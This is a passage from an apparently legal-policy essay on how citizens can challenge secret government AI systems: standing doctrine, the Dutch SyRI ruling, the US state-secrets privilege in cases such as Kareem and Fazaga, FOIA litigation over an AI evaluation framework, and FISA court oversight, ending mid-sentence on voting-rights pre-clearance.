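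Congress can still do a good deal within these limits, because losing money and having someone pry into private matters are both traditional injuries. In 2025 a judge let two unions of federal employees sue under the Privacy Act over DOGE's access to personnel records, comparing the harm to an intrusion on privacy. EFF says the records cover tens of millions of people. But a federal appeals court in Virginia doubted a similar comparison that August, so a right based on privacy alone would be uncertain.

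A right to a proper procedure may be safer. In a footnote to *Lujan*, Scalia gave the example of someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam. She can sue if the government fails to prepare the required environmental study, even though the dam may be years away and the study might not change the decision. Congress could likewise require an agency to test an AI system before using it on benefit files, and let anyone whose file the system would process sue to enforce that duty. A recipient would need a real interest at stake, and her monthly payment should count as one, but she would not have to prove that the system would make a mistake in her case.

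People who live near a development can challenge its environmental assessment in court for ignoring an important effect or using poor methods. Metcalf and colleagues want impact assessments for algorithms to give the public a similar way to object. Without it, they argue, regulators would gradually adopt the priorities of the companies they oversee.

State legislatures have more freedom, because the federal Constitution's limits on standing do not bind state courts. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that a plaintiff does not need a factual injury if the legislature has given her a right to sue. North Carolina could therefore give every resident a right to enforce its notice rule in state court. That right would cover the state's own AI systems, but not federal ones.

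### States, organisations and members of Congress

State governments have lawyers and money, and they can often show a financial loss. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court let Missouri challenge student loan cancellation because a loan company the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees. But a state cannot sue the federal government simply to protect its residents. If a federal AI system wrongly stopped disability payments, a state would have to show its own costs, such as paying to shelter more people.

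Judges may find those costs too indirect. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court refused to let Texas and Louisiana challenge federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, although the states had shown they would spend more on prisons and services. Justice Kavanaugh warned that almost any federal policy affects a state's budget in some way.

Organisations can sue for injuries to themselves as well as to their members. The three unions say that fear of monitoring has made it harder to recruit and organise, and that they had to spend money on legal help and training for noncitizens. The spending is the weaker argument, because the Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by devoting resources to opposing a policy. The unions' best answer is that the programme directly interferes with work they were already doing.

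The ballroom case also suggests that an organisation should not rely on one member with one kind of injury. A group challenging a benefits system would do better to name ten recipients, including some who have already lost payments and some whose payments have a set cancellation date, than to name one expert who disapproves of the system.

*Raines v. Byrd* (1997) held that six members of Congress could not challenge a law merely because it weakened their votes, so individual members may also struggle to sue when the executive ignores a statute. A whole chamber has a better claim, but it must first agree to sue. Molly Roberts mentions proposals for Congress to bring its own lawsuit over the ballroom and expects that any ruling would come too late. With a benefits programme that takes three and a half days, the House might not have time to vote on whether to sue.

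### Courts that let associations sue

Dorf writes that virtually no other constitutional democracy limits standing as strictly as the United States. Dutch law, for example, lets an association or foundation sue to protect other people's interests without presenting a victim, as long as its founding documents commit it to protecting those interests.

Dutch civil-society groups used this rule against SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. A 2014 law let public bodies combine records on work, fines, property, debts, benefits and other subjects. A risk model then flagged people for investigation. The government kept the model secret and did not automatically tell people they had been flagged, so almost nobody could have shown the personal injury that *Lujan* requires. The groups sued in 2018, and a large trade union joined them.

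On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the government could use new technology to fight fraud. But they could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and neither could the people it flagged. They held that the law did not strike a fair balance and could not have legal effect. The government did not appeal.

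Secrecy of that kind was one of the main reasons the government lost in The Hague, though in the United States it would have helped the government on standing. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach to surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a magazine editor challenge Russia's phone-interception system without proof that anyone had listened to his calls, because the system could affect any mobile phone user and Russian law offered no effective way to complain. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* would have had a much better chance under that rule.

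Even with broad standing, the Dutch courts took almost two years to decide the SyRI case, and the ruling came six years after the law. The same rules failed to prevent a worse scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It had used a risk-scoring model since 2013 to choose which claims to examine. An association could have challenged the model without finding a victim, but it would first have had to know that the model existed.

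## Can the government keep the facts from the court?

Someone who knows about a secret system and has standing to challenge it can still lose, because the proof is in the government's files. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge can order the other side to hand over its files. The state-secrets privilege lets the US government refuse on national-security grounds, even if the plaintiff says the government is trying to kill him.

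The state-secrets privilege would rarely matter in a dispute over benefits, because a benefits agency has few military or diplomatic secrets. The agency might claim a weaker privilege, such as the one covering officials' internal discussions, but a judge can often override those if the plaintiff needs the evidence badly enough. The state-secrets privilege matters much more when a government uses AI for surveillance, deportation or military strikes. In March 2025 the US government claimed it over details of the deportation flights to El Salvador, although anyone could follow the planes on flight-tracking websites.

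### How the privilege works

In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, 6–3, without reading the report. The Court noted that the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify, which gave the widows another way to prove their case.

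Judges still follow *Reynolds*. Judge Rosemary Collyer set out the steps in 2019 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kareem v. Haspel*:

1. The head of the department responsible for the information must formally claim the privilege, after considering the matter personally. A private company cannot claim it.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would harm national security. She reads officials' sworn statements, some of them in private, but does not have to look at the secret evidence itself.
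3. If she accepts the claim, nobody may use the evidence, and she decides whether the case can continue without it.

At the second step, a plaintiff's need for the evidence affects only how closely the judge examines the government's claim of secrecy. Once the judge accepts that the evidence is a state secret, no need can outweigh the privilege. A criminal defendant is better off, because the government must either disclose what the defence needs or drop the charges. When the government is the defendant in a civil case, it can withhold the evidence and continue the conduct being challenged.

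The third step decides whether the plaintiff loses one piece of evidence or the whole case. Judges dismiss the case if any of these is true:

- the plaintiff cannot prove the basic claim without the secret;
- the government cannot defend itself without the secret;
- continuing would create an unjustifiable risk of revealing the secret, even if neither side needs to use it.

Suppose police detain a man because an AI system flagged him, and he sues. He can probably continue with other evidence if the government keeps secret only the location of the camera that photographed him, but he probably has no case if it keeps secret whether the system flagged him at all.

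The Air Force later declassified the *Reynolds* accident report, and a victim's daughter found it online in 2000. According to FindLaw, the report contained nothing about secret equipment but did show evidence that the military's mistakes had caused the deaths. An appeals court rejected the families' claim of fraud in 2005, reasoning that in the early Cold War even ordinary details of how the bomber worked might have been worth protecting. But a judge who had read the report could at least have asked why the Air Force needed to hide that it had failed to install heat shields.

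### From one report to whole lawsuits

In *Reynolds*, the widows lost a document and later settled. In more recent cases, the privilege has often ended the lawsuit.

Five men said the CIA had secretly flown them abroad to be tortured. They sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that they said had planned the flights, and the government joined the lawsuit to claim the state secrets privilege. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court dismissed the case, 6–5. The majority assumed the men might be able to make their basic case from public evidence, but thought any trial would risk exposing secrets. People harmed by a secret AI system therefore can't avoid the privilege by suing the company that built it.

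Wikimedia's challenge to internet surveillance ended similarly. In 2021 an appeals court held that Wikimedia had enough public evidence to create a real dispute about whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had copied its communications. The court dismissed the case anyway, because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the surveillance worked.

In *United States v. Zubaydah*, decided on 3 March 2022, the Supreme Court let the government withhold the location of a secret CIA prison, even though the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held Abu Zubaydah there, in Poland. Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence about the prison to Polish prosecutors. The Supreme Court reasoned that their evidence would amount to official confirmation and might make foreign intelligence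 services less willing to cooperate. Justice Gorsuch objected that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens". Under this ruling, leaked slides about a military AI system could help someone start a lawsuit, but officials could refuse to confirm that the slides were accurate.

### *Fazaga*, from 2011 to 2026

In 2006 and 2007, FBI informant Craig Monteilh posed as a convert to Islam and gathered information about Muslims in Orange County, California. According to CAIR, a Muslim civil-rights group, three of them sued in 2011, saying the FBI had targeted them solely for their religion. The trial judge dismissed those claims because the government could not defend itself without secret evidence about whom it had investigated and why.

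The plaintiffs argued that a section of FISA, the surveillance statute, required the judge to examine the evidence in private instead. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument on 4 March 2022, as Ballotpedia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* records. The Court did not decide whether the privilege comes from the Constitution or is only a judge-made rule, according to *RELEASE*, a statement by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that had filed a brief. Congress could change a judge-made rule much more freely.

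In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the religion claims on another ground. It held that before a judge can dismiss a case because the government says it needs secret evidence for its defence, the government must show her the evidence in private and she must find that the defence would succeed.

If the FBI says it investigated a man because of an intercepted phone call, under the Ninth Circuit's rule the judge would read the transcript to see whether it justified the investigation. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (December 2025) argued that this reversed the purpose of the privilege, which is to remove secret evidence from a case, not to let a judge decide the case with it. The department added that it can drop a prosecution that becomes too dangerous to continue, but it cannot drop a lawsuit someone else brought.

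The brief also had to address *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), in which a man said the FBI had refused to hire him because of his father's political activity. While reviewing the privilege claim, the judges read a secret statement and were satisfied that it gave the real reason, which had nothing to do with the father. They dismissed the case because at trial the man would have been trying to persuade a jury of something false. The department said that *Molerio* did not require judges to test every secret defence. But the case shows that judges can test a secret defence without revealing it, and dismissing a case is fairer to the plaintiff if an independent judge has read the evidence first.

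Meanwhile Monteilh had changed his story in unsworn letters. He wrote that he and the plaintiffs' lawyers had invented most of the information in his earlier sworn statements, and that the FBI had followed specific evidence about particular people. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government says he now describes the lawsuit as revenge for his arrest and imprisonment after the operation. The plaintiffs see no reason to believe the new account but agree that the trial court should investigate it.

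On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court cancelled the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider "in light of recent factual developments", according to the docket for *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2025). The judgment followed on 8 May. No trial court ruling is known since then, and after 15 years no court has decided whether the FBI broke the law. The Supreme Court did not say whether the Ninth Circuit's rule was right, so judges still have no settled answer on how closely they must examine a secret defence.

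### The journalists who feared a kill list

In 2017 two journalists sued the president, the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, saying that the United States had put them on a list of people it might kill. An algorithm was central only to the claim of Ahmad Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen who had worked for Al Jazeera for more than 20 years. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other leaders of armed groups, and his work required frequent contact with people who knew terrorists.

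Zaidan's name appeared in leaked documents about SKYNET, an NSA programme that looked for suspected terrorists in metadata, such as records of whom people called and where they travelled. The slides, which The Intercept published in 2015, described applying machine learning to the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. The best version had a reported false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent, which would mean about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million people. In such records, a journalist who travels to meet militants might well look like a courier.

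The second plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, was an American freelancer covering rebels in Syria. He based his case on five narrow escapes between June and August 2016. Two strikes hit his office while he was inside. Another hit the place where he had been setting up an interview, just after he had walked up a nearby hill. A Hellfire missile destroyed a vehicle he had been using and flipped the one he was sitting in. In the fifth, shrapnel hit him and his colleagues.

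In June 2018, Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the government's first attempt to have *Zaidan v. Trump* dismissed. She let Zaidan rely on the leaked documents but held that he lacked standing. Even if SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist, he had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on that list. To find standing, she would have had to assume that everyone SKYNET flagged was also on the kill list, and she saw no evidence for that.

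Judge Collyer let Kareem's case continue. The government argued that a reporter in a war zone should expect explosions and that Syria might have been trying to kill him. Collyer replied that Kareem needed only a plausible explanation at this stage, not the most likely one. The government conceded that the United States used missiles of the kind he described.

She then ruled that a court could not judge whether Kareem belonged on the list, or whether officials had followed President Obama's 2013 guidance on lethal strikes, which gave them a procedure but no test for choosing targets. But a court could decide a US citizen's claim that he had a constitutional right to be heard before his government decided to kill him. She also rejected, for the time being, the argument that the case concerned military action "in the field", because Kareem was challenging a decision that officials had allegedly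 made in Washington.

That distinction could help someone challenge a lethal AI system. Officials in a capital might approve the model, its data and the score at which a person becomes a target long before any strike. A court might be able to review those decisions even if it could not review an officer's choices in battle. The argument would be weaker if an AI weapon chose its own targets from what its sensors detected on the battlefield. It would be much weaker for a foreign citizen like Zaidan with few ties to the United States.

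### Why Kareem lost

The two sides spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read anything Kareem wanted to submit, but he asked to see its information first so that he could answer it. In January 2019 the government claimed the state-secrets privilege. The acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, and the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, each made a public statement and a secret one.

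Kareem first argued that the privilege could not apply when his life was at stake. Collyer agreed that his need was "unquestionably strong" and said she had examined the claim closely, but she held that the privilege was absolute. He then asked her to let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence, as they can in criminal cases. She refused because this was a civil case. The government would have had to disclose the classified evidence that mattered to Kareem's defence, with protections, if it had prosecuted him for terrorism, but it did not have to disclose any in his lawsuit alleging that it was trying to kill him without a trial.

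He also pointed out that officials had publicly admitted killing another American, Anwar al-Awlaki. Collyer replied that disclosing one target did not oblige them to disclose others. Finally, he argued that earlier plaintiffs had complained about past government actions, while he wanted to prevent one it might still take. She accepted the difference but did not think it changed the result. In September 2019 she dismissed the case on all three possible grounds.

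The D.C. Circuit gave another reason in January 2021. Judge Henderson wrote that no facts established that the missiles were American or aimed at Kareem, and that his theory did not "cross the line from conceivable to plausible" (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case and gave no reason, according to the human-rights group Reprieve.

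After the two dismissals, a future plaintiff has very little chance of having his case heard. To pass the D.C. Circuit's test, he needs strong evidence that the government is targeting him, and probably only the government has that evidence. If he passes, the government can still claim the privilege. Zaidan came closest to having such evidence, because somebody had leaked the algorithm's scores, but he could not show what officials did with them. A later plaintiff would need another leak that linked the scores to the strikes.

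### The government's reasons

The government had serious reasons for secrecy in *Kareem*. Shanahan and Coats said that a person who learned he was a target could change his behaviour and escape. Even if he learned only that the government had information about him, he might work out which friend was an informant or which phone was unsafe.

Officials also can't reassure everyone who is not a target. If they told a thousand worried journalists that they were not on the list and refused to answer one more, that journalist would know they were on it. Similarly, a court that let people sue to find out whether they were on the list would attract real terrorists as well as reporters. The government therefore has to give everyone the same non-answer, including people it has no interest in.

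AI gives the government another reason for secrecy. If a system flags people who change SIM cards often and travel between certain cities, anyone who learns this can stop doing it. An opponent who could see the scores for a few test accounts might work out what else the system looks for. Disclosure could ruin a system that took years to build, and officials might replace it with a cruder one that made more mistakes.

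These reasons justify hiding a current target's name and the features a model uses. They are less convincing for hiding the model's error rate, the legal rules for using it, or the rank of the official who must approve a strike. Knowing that a system has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, for example, could help a court a great deal but would be of little use to a terrorist.

### The double black box

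The law professor Ashley Deeks, who has advised the White House on national security, calls secret military AI a "double black box" because the AI's reasoning is hard to follow and the programme that uses it is classified (*The Double Black Box*, 2025). The public cannot see into the programme. Members of the congressional intelligence committees, inspectors general and judges sometimes can, but they may not understand the model.

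In *Kareem*, the secret facts would have been of a familiar kind. If Kareem was on a list, an agency had nominated him, senior officials had discussed him, and somebody had probably written down why. An AI system might instead have given him a score of 0.94 after comparing thousands of details of his calls and travel. Officials could tell a judge which data and which version of the model had produced the score, and how the model had performed in tests, but they might not know themselves why he scored 0.94.

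This would not make the privilege harder to claim, because the department head has to judge the harm from disclosure and can do that without understanding the model. But it could change whether the government has a defence. In *Fazaga*, the government says that secret evidence explains why it chose the people it investigated. If the only explanation is a score that nobody can interpret, a judge may find no lawful reason in the evidence, but only by reading it before dismissing the case. The dispute that the Supreme Court left open in April therefore matters more for AI than for human decisions.

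The Supreme Court held in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) that an American whom the military detains as an enemy fighter must receive notice of the factual basis for that decision and a fair chance to answer it. An AI model's score alone provides little factual basis, so a citizen detained because of one could argue that officials had denied him due process, even if the model was usually right.

An AI system is easier to examine than an official in one respect, because an engineer can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a meeting from 2016. The engineer could remove Kareem's interviews from the data and see whether his score fell below the threshold. This works only if the agency has kept the exact version of the model and the data it used. On the first day of a case, before deciding whether the privilege applies, a judge could probably order the agency to preserve both,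 since such an order would reveal nothing to the public.

### Examining the evidence in private

The simplest remedy is for the judge to read the secret evidence alone. Federal judges do not need a security clearance, and Collyer, who was also the presiding judge of the surveillance court at the time, had plenty of experience with classified material. But in *Kareem* she could use what she read only to decide whether the information was secret, not whether putting the plaintiff on a list was lawful. The Ninth Circuit's rule would have let judges use the evidence for more than that, but they would still have heard only the government's explanation of it.

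Lawyers with security clearances could argue against the government when evidence is secret. Such lawyers already represent prisoners at Guantánamo and see some of the classified evidence. Britain has a similar arrangement for civil cases under a 2013 law, in which a security-cleared "special advocate" sees the secret evidence and argues for the plaintiff in a closed hearing. If the government refuses to disclose something the judge thinks it should, the judge can forbid it to rely on that point or make it concede the point. Secrecy can therefore weaken the government's own case, whereas in American cases it usually harms only the plaintiff's.

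Special advocates are seriously handicapped because they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent after seeing the secret evidence. An advocate for Zaidan might learn that the model had flagged a trip to Peshawar, but could not ask him whether he went there for an interview. Each additional person who sees a secret also makes a leak more likely, and in the United States the executive decides who gets a clearance.

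A summary could let the plaintiff answer for himself. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets the government replace a secret document with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts, if this gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". A summary for Zaidan might have said that he was suspected because he had repeatedly met leaders of armed groups. He could then have shown the judge the broadcast interviews without learning how anyone had tracked him. Officials would find the summary harder to write if they did not know which facts had affected the model's output, and a vague sentence such as "your pattern of communications resembled that of a terrorist" would give him almost nothing to answer.

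A technical expert could help the judge, and Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already lets judges appoint their own. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit refused to stop a trial judge from appointing a security-cleared special master to help sort classified documents about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. That was a freedom-of-information case, so it does not show that a judge could do the same after accepting a claim of state secrets.

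In a case like Zaidan's, an expert could work through these steps:

1. Confirm that the agency has preserved the version of the model that scored the plaintiff.
2. Run the plaintiff's data through it again and check that the score is the same.
3. Change one group of facts at a time, such as the trips he made for interviews, to see which ones matter.
4. Run the model on 200 people known to be journalists or aid workers and count how many it flags.
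5. Give the full results to the judge in private, and a short conclusion to both sides.

If the model flagged 40 of the 200, the judge would know that it often mistook reporting for terrorism. The public conclusion could include this finding without revealing any of the model's features. These tests would not show what officials did after seeing a score, so the judge would also need records of how often they rejected the model's suggestions.

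An expert and a cleared lawyer would probably achieve more together than separately, because the lawyer would know which facts to dispute and the expert could test them. But current law gives a plaintiff no right to either once a judge accepts the privilege. Congress would have to create that right, and presidents would probably argue that the Constitution forbids it. The Supreme Court avoided that question in 2022.

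### Suing for the records

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without showing an injury, which avoids the problem of standing. A request can't stop a programme, but it may produce the evidence that a later plaintiff needs.

A current case concerns the government's control of private AI models, but anyone who asked for the rules of a secret State AI would face the same obstacles. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that would give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before their release. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of those involved and the legal authority for it. It made the same request about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find.

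Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked a judge to make the agencies produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of that month. It argued that companies were already submitting models under rules that outsiders could not read, and that Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE depended on. Courts sometimes order agencies to speed up. In February 2026 a judge in Washington required faster processing of requests for records about the Justice Department's efforts to get voter data, according to Mealey's *Injunction Request Partially Granted In FOIA Row Over DOJ Bid* (2026).

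The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and said it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

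The government said in October that disclosing the framework could gravely damage national security. A judge has good reason to question that claim. In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would broadcast them, and the president's order had provided for classifying only the method of deciding which models the framework covers. The claim may still be valid, because officials can sometimes classify a record after someone asks for it. The government also says that the names of the trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. That reason has some force, because a hacker would like to know which firms have early access to a model that finds security flaws.

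Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a similar distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." The same distinction would work well for a State AI. An agency could keep a model's features secret and still publish who may use it, for what purposes and under which law.

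Even a complete refusal gives the requester some information, because agencies in these lawsuits usually have to provide an index that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny reports that the government's index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners. The only legal authority the government cited was a draft executive order from May. A company challenging the framework could reasonably ask why the government cited no statute. Judges could require a similar index in state-secrets cases about AI, listing each model, test report and log without describing its contents.

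FOIA is usually too slow for an emergency. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and had their largest backlog ever. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. But a judge who doubts the government's reasons for withholding records can read them in private, which would take less than an hour for a seven-page framework, and order the release of any part that the law does not protect.

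## Does prior approval restrain the government?

A government that needs a court's approval has to show the court its secrets, and nobody has to prove standing first. But the judge usually hears only the government's side. The US surveillance court created by FISA has worked this way for more than 40 years, so its record is a good test of whether such judges ever stop the government from acting.

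### How often the surveillance court refuses

From 1979 to 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down 11 of about 33,900 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. But those figures did not count an application as refused if officials rewrote or dropped it after the court raised doubts about a draft. The government normally sends the court that draft at least seven days before it wants a decision.

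Since 2015, court administrators have had to publish counts that include draft applications. An application counts as refused if officials drop it after learning that the court would not approve it. The table covers applications for wiretaps and physical searches. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and the Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress the 2025 figures in April.

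| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 307 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Refused in part | 15 | 15 |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 |

The judges changed or refused 26 percent of applications, including drafts, in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. The department's own count covers only final applications. By that count, it filed 254 in 2025, and the court modified eight. The court therefore looks much stricter when drafts are counted.

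The published counts do not separate large modifications from small ones. The judge may remove a phone number from the order, shorten the surveillance or just ask for an extra report. The counts also leave out cases in which officials added facts to satisfy the judge.

Even an accurate count of refusals does not measure how careful the judges are. If officials know that a judge is strict, they will send her only strong applications and she will refuse few, so her record will look much like that of a judge who approves everything. To tell the two apart, somebody has to compare the approved applications with the evidence in the government's files.

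### What the judges did not know about Carter Page

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, made that comparison for one target, Carter Page, in a December 2019 report. Page was a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. One of the court's judges approved surveillance of him in October 2016, and three others renewed the order in 2017. Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

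The FBI treated Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious, but did not tell the court that he had been an approved contact of the CIA for several years and had told the CIA about some of those meetings. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source". The lawyer later pleaded guilty and received probation. The FBI also left out that an important source had contradicted parts of the allegations it was relying on.

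Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders were invalid. Four judges had read the applications, and a stricter judge would probably have approved them too, because nothing in them showed what was missing.

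Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was typical. FBI agents are supposed to keep a "Woods file" for each application, with a document supporting every fact they state. His staff chose 29 applications to monitor Americans. The FBI could not find the files for four of them, and the other 25 averaged about 20 apparent problems each. The government reviewed all 29 and reported 209 errors to the court, four of which it considered important. A 2021 audit found that at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications had missing or incomplete files.

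Most of these errors were minor, such as a wrong date, so the Page applications were probably much worse than average. But a Woods file only shows whether the facts in an application have support. The worst problems in the Page case were facts that the FBI had left out, and this kind of audit would mostly miss those.

The court reacted strongly once it knew. Judge Collyer, who had approved the first Page order and later decided the *Kareem* case, publicly rebuked the FBI and demanded a plan to prevent a repeat. Her successor as presiding judge, James Boasberg, barred officials facing discipline over the Page applications from working on new ones. However, the FBI had already tried to fix similar problems in 2001, when it introduced Woods files after the government admitted errors in about 75 applications.

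### Improper searches under Section 702

Under Section 702 the court approves a whole programme, so later misuse matters more than errors in any single application. FBI staff may search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number only if they have good reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence.

In April 2022, Judge Rudolph Contreras renewed the programme in an opinion that described nearly 300,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2021, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023). FBI staff had searched for people arrested at protests and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread" and warned that the court might have to limit how many FBI staff could use the data. EFF objected that he had imposed only the restrictions the FBI had proposed.

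In the summer of 2021, the FBI made a change of its own by setting its software to leave Section 702 data out of searches unless the user chose to include it. Previously, searches had covered that data unless the user excluded it. Searches about Americans fell by 93 percent, from about 3.2 million in the first six months of that year to about 223,000 in the last six, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The drop overstates the effect of the new setting, because nearly all of the searches in the first half came from a few batches that one user ran to find victims of a Russian hacking campaign. The FBI had also begun requiring a lawyer to approve large batches.

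The number fell to 5,518 in 2024 but rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Under a 2024 law, a supervisor or lawyer must approve each of these searches in advance, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check it afterwards. The department found that 98.66 percent of the searches in the law's first year followed the rules. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, think the changes are working but worry that paperwork and fear of discipline now discourage agents from running lawful searches that could reveal a threat. The board had only one member when it published the staff's report, and no quorum had voted on it.

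The compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI recorded. Since 2014, one FBI system had let analysts filter their results by the people in a conversation. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use of this filter was a new search that needed its own approval and record. Nobody can now find out how often analysts had used it. The board's staff consider the privacy risk small, because the filter almost always returned messages that the first search had already found. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, replies that without audits of those searches the reported improvement can't be taken at face value.

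On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme again but objected to tools that analysts use to process messages (The American Prospect, 2026, citing *The New York Times*). According to the Brennan Center's summary of press reports, the FBI had been using another filter like the one it had switched off, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. Senator Wyden (2026), who has read the ruling, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses". The government has not published the ruling, and EPIC, a privacy group, is suing for its release. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also citing the *Times*, reported in April that the Justice Department was appealing.

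The court has found violations for years and has kept renewing the programme. One likely reason is that refusal would deprive the government of important intelligence. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information that the NSA had collected under Section 702. A judge who thinks that 2 percent of the searches are illegal will not want to end all of the collection. She would face the same difficulty with an AI system that pays millions of benefits correctly and wrongly stops a few thousand, unless the law let her suspend only the faulty part.

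In 2018 Congress required separate approval for some of the searches that worried it most. If the FBI was investigating a crime unrelated to national security, it needed a court order before reading the results of a search about an American. By September 2023 the government had reported a handful of cases in which the law required an order, but the FBI had never asked for one, so the court had no chance to refuse.

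### What the outside lawyers have changed

Since 2015 the court has been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, known as amici curiae. Their clearest success came after the FBI proposed in 2018 to keep records of its Section 702 searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) argued that this broke the law Congress had passed in 2018. Judge Boasberg had already ruled against the FBI, and the Court of Review upheld his ruling, as Lawfare recounts. The FBI had to revise its rules, and Boasberg approved the new version in December 2019, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

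Those records have helped, because the government can hardly audit every search about an American without knowing which searches those are. The outside lawyers had also wanted staff to write down their reasons before reading an American's messages, and the FBI began requiring this in 2021.

The outside lawyers had a smaller success in 2025, when the government asked the court to let it collect information on drug trafficking under Section 702. The NSA searches Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, and the lawyers warned that these searches would return more information about Americans if the new collection went ahead. The government responded by limiting what the NSA could pass on.

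Congress now requires the court to appoint at least one outside lawyer for every Section 702 renewal, unless the court finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Appointments are much rarer in ordinary cases. In 2024 the surveillance courts made seven, while the government submitted 352 applications in addition to its Section 702 requests. Outside lawyers are better placed to find a weak legal argument than a missing fact, so more appointments might not have prevented the errors in the Page case. An outside lawyer cannot ask the target whether he ever worked with the CIA.

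### Voting changes before and after 2013

Under the Voting Rights Act, local voters and civil-rights groups could tell the Justice Department what officials had left out of their submissions. The department received between 14,000 and 20,000 voting changes in a typical year, far more than the surveillance court's few hundred applications.

The Justice Department refused few of the changes submitted to it under the Voting Rights Act. In *Shelby County v. Holder*, Chief Justice Roberts noted that the attorney general had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the Act's first decade but only 0.16 percent in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. He took the decline as evidence that the South had changed. Justice Ginsburg thought the law was deterring officials, and compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm "because you are not getting wet". She also pointed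 out that a tiny percentage of a large number of proposals can still be many proposals. The department had blocked more than 700 changes between 1982 and 2006, and officials had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others, often after the department asked for more information.

The Court's decision in *Shelby County* ended most pre-clearance in June 2013, which partly tested these explanations. The same day, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter-identification law that a federal court had blocked. The next day, a leading state senator in North Carolina said lawmakers could now go ahead with the "full bill". They passed a law that required identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. Before *Shelby County*, the state would have had to wait for approval to enforce it. Instead, parts of the law applied in the 2014 election, before a federal appeals court struck it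 down in July 2016, finding that it targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision".

Researchers disagree about how much the decision affected turnout:

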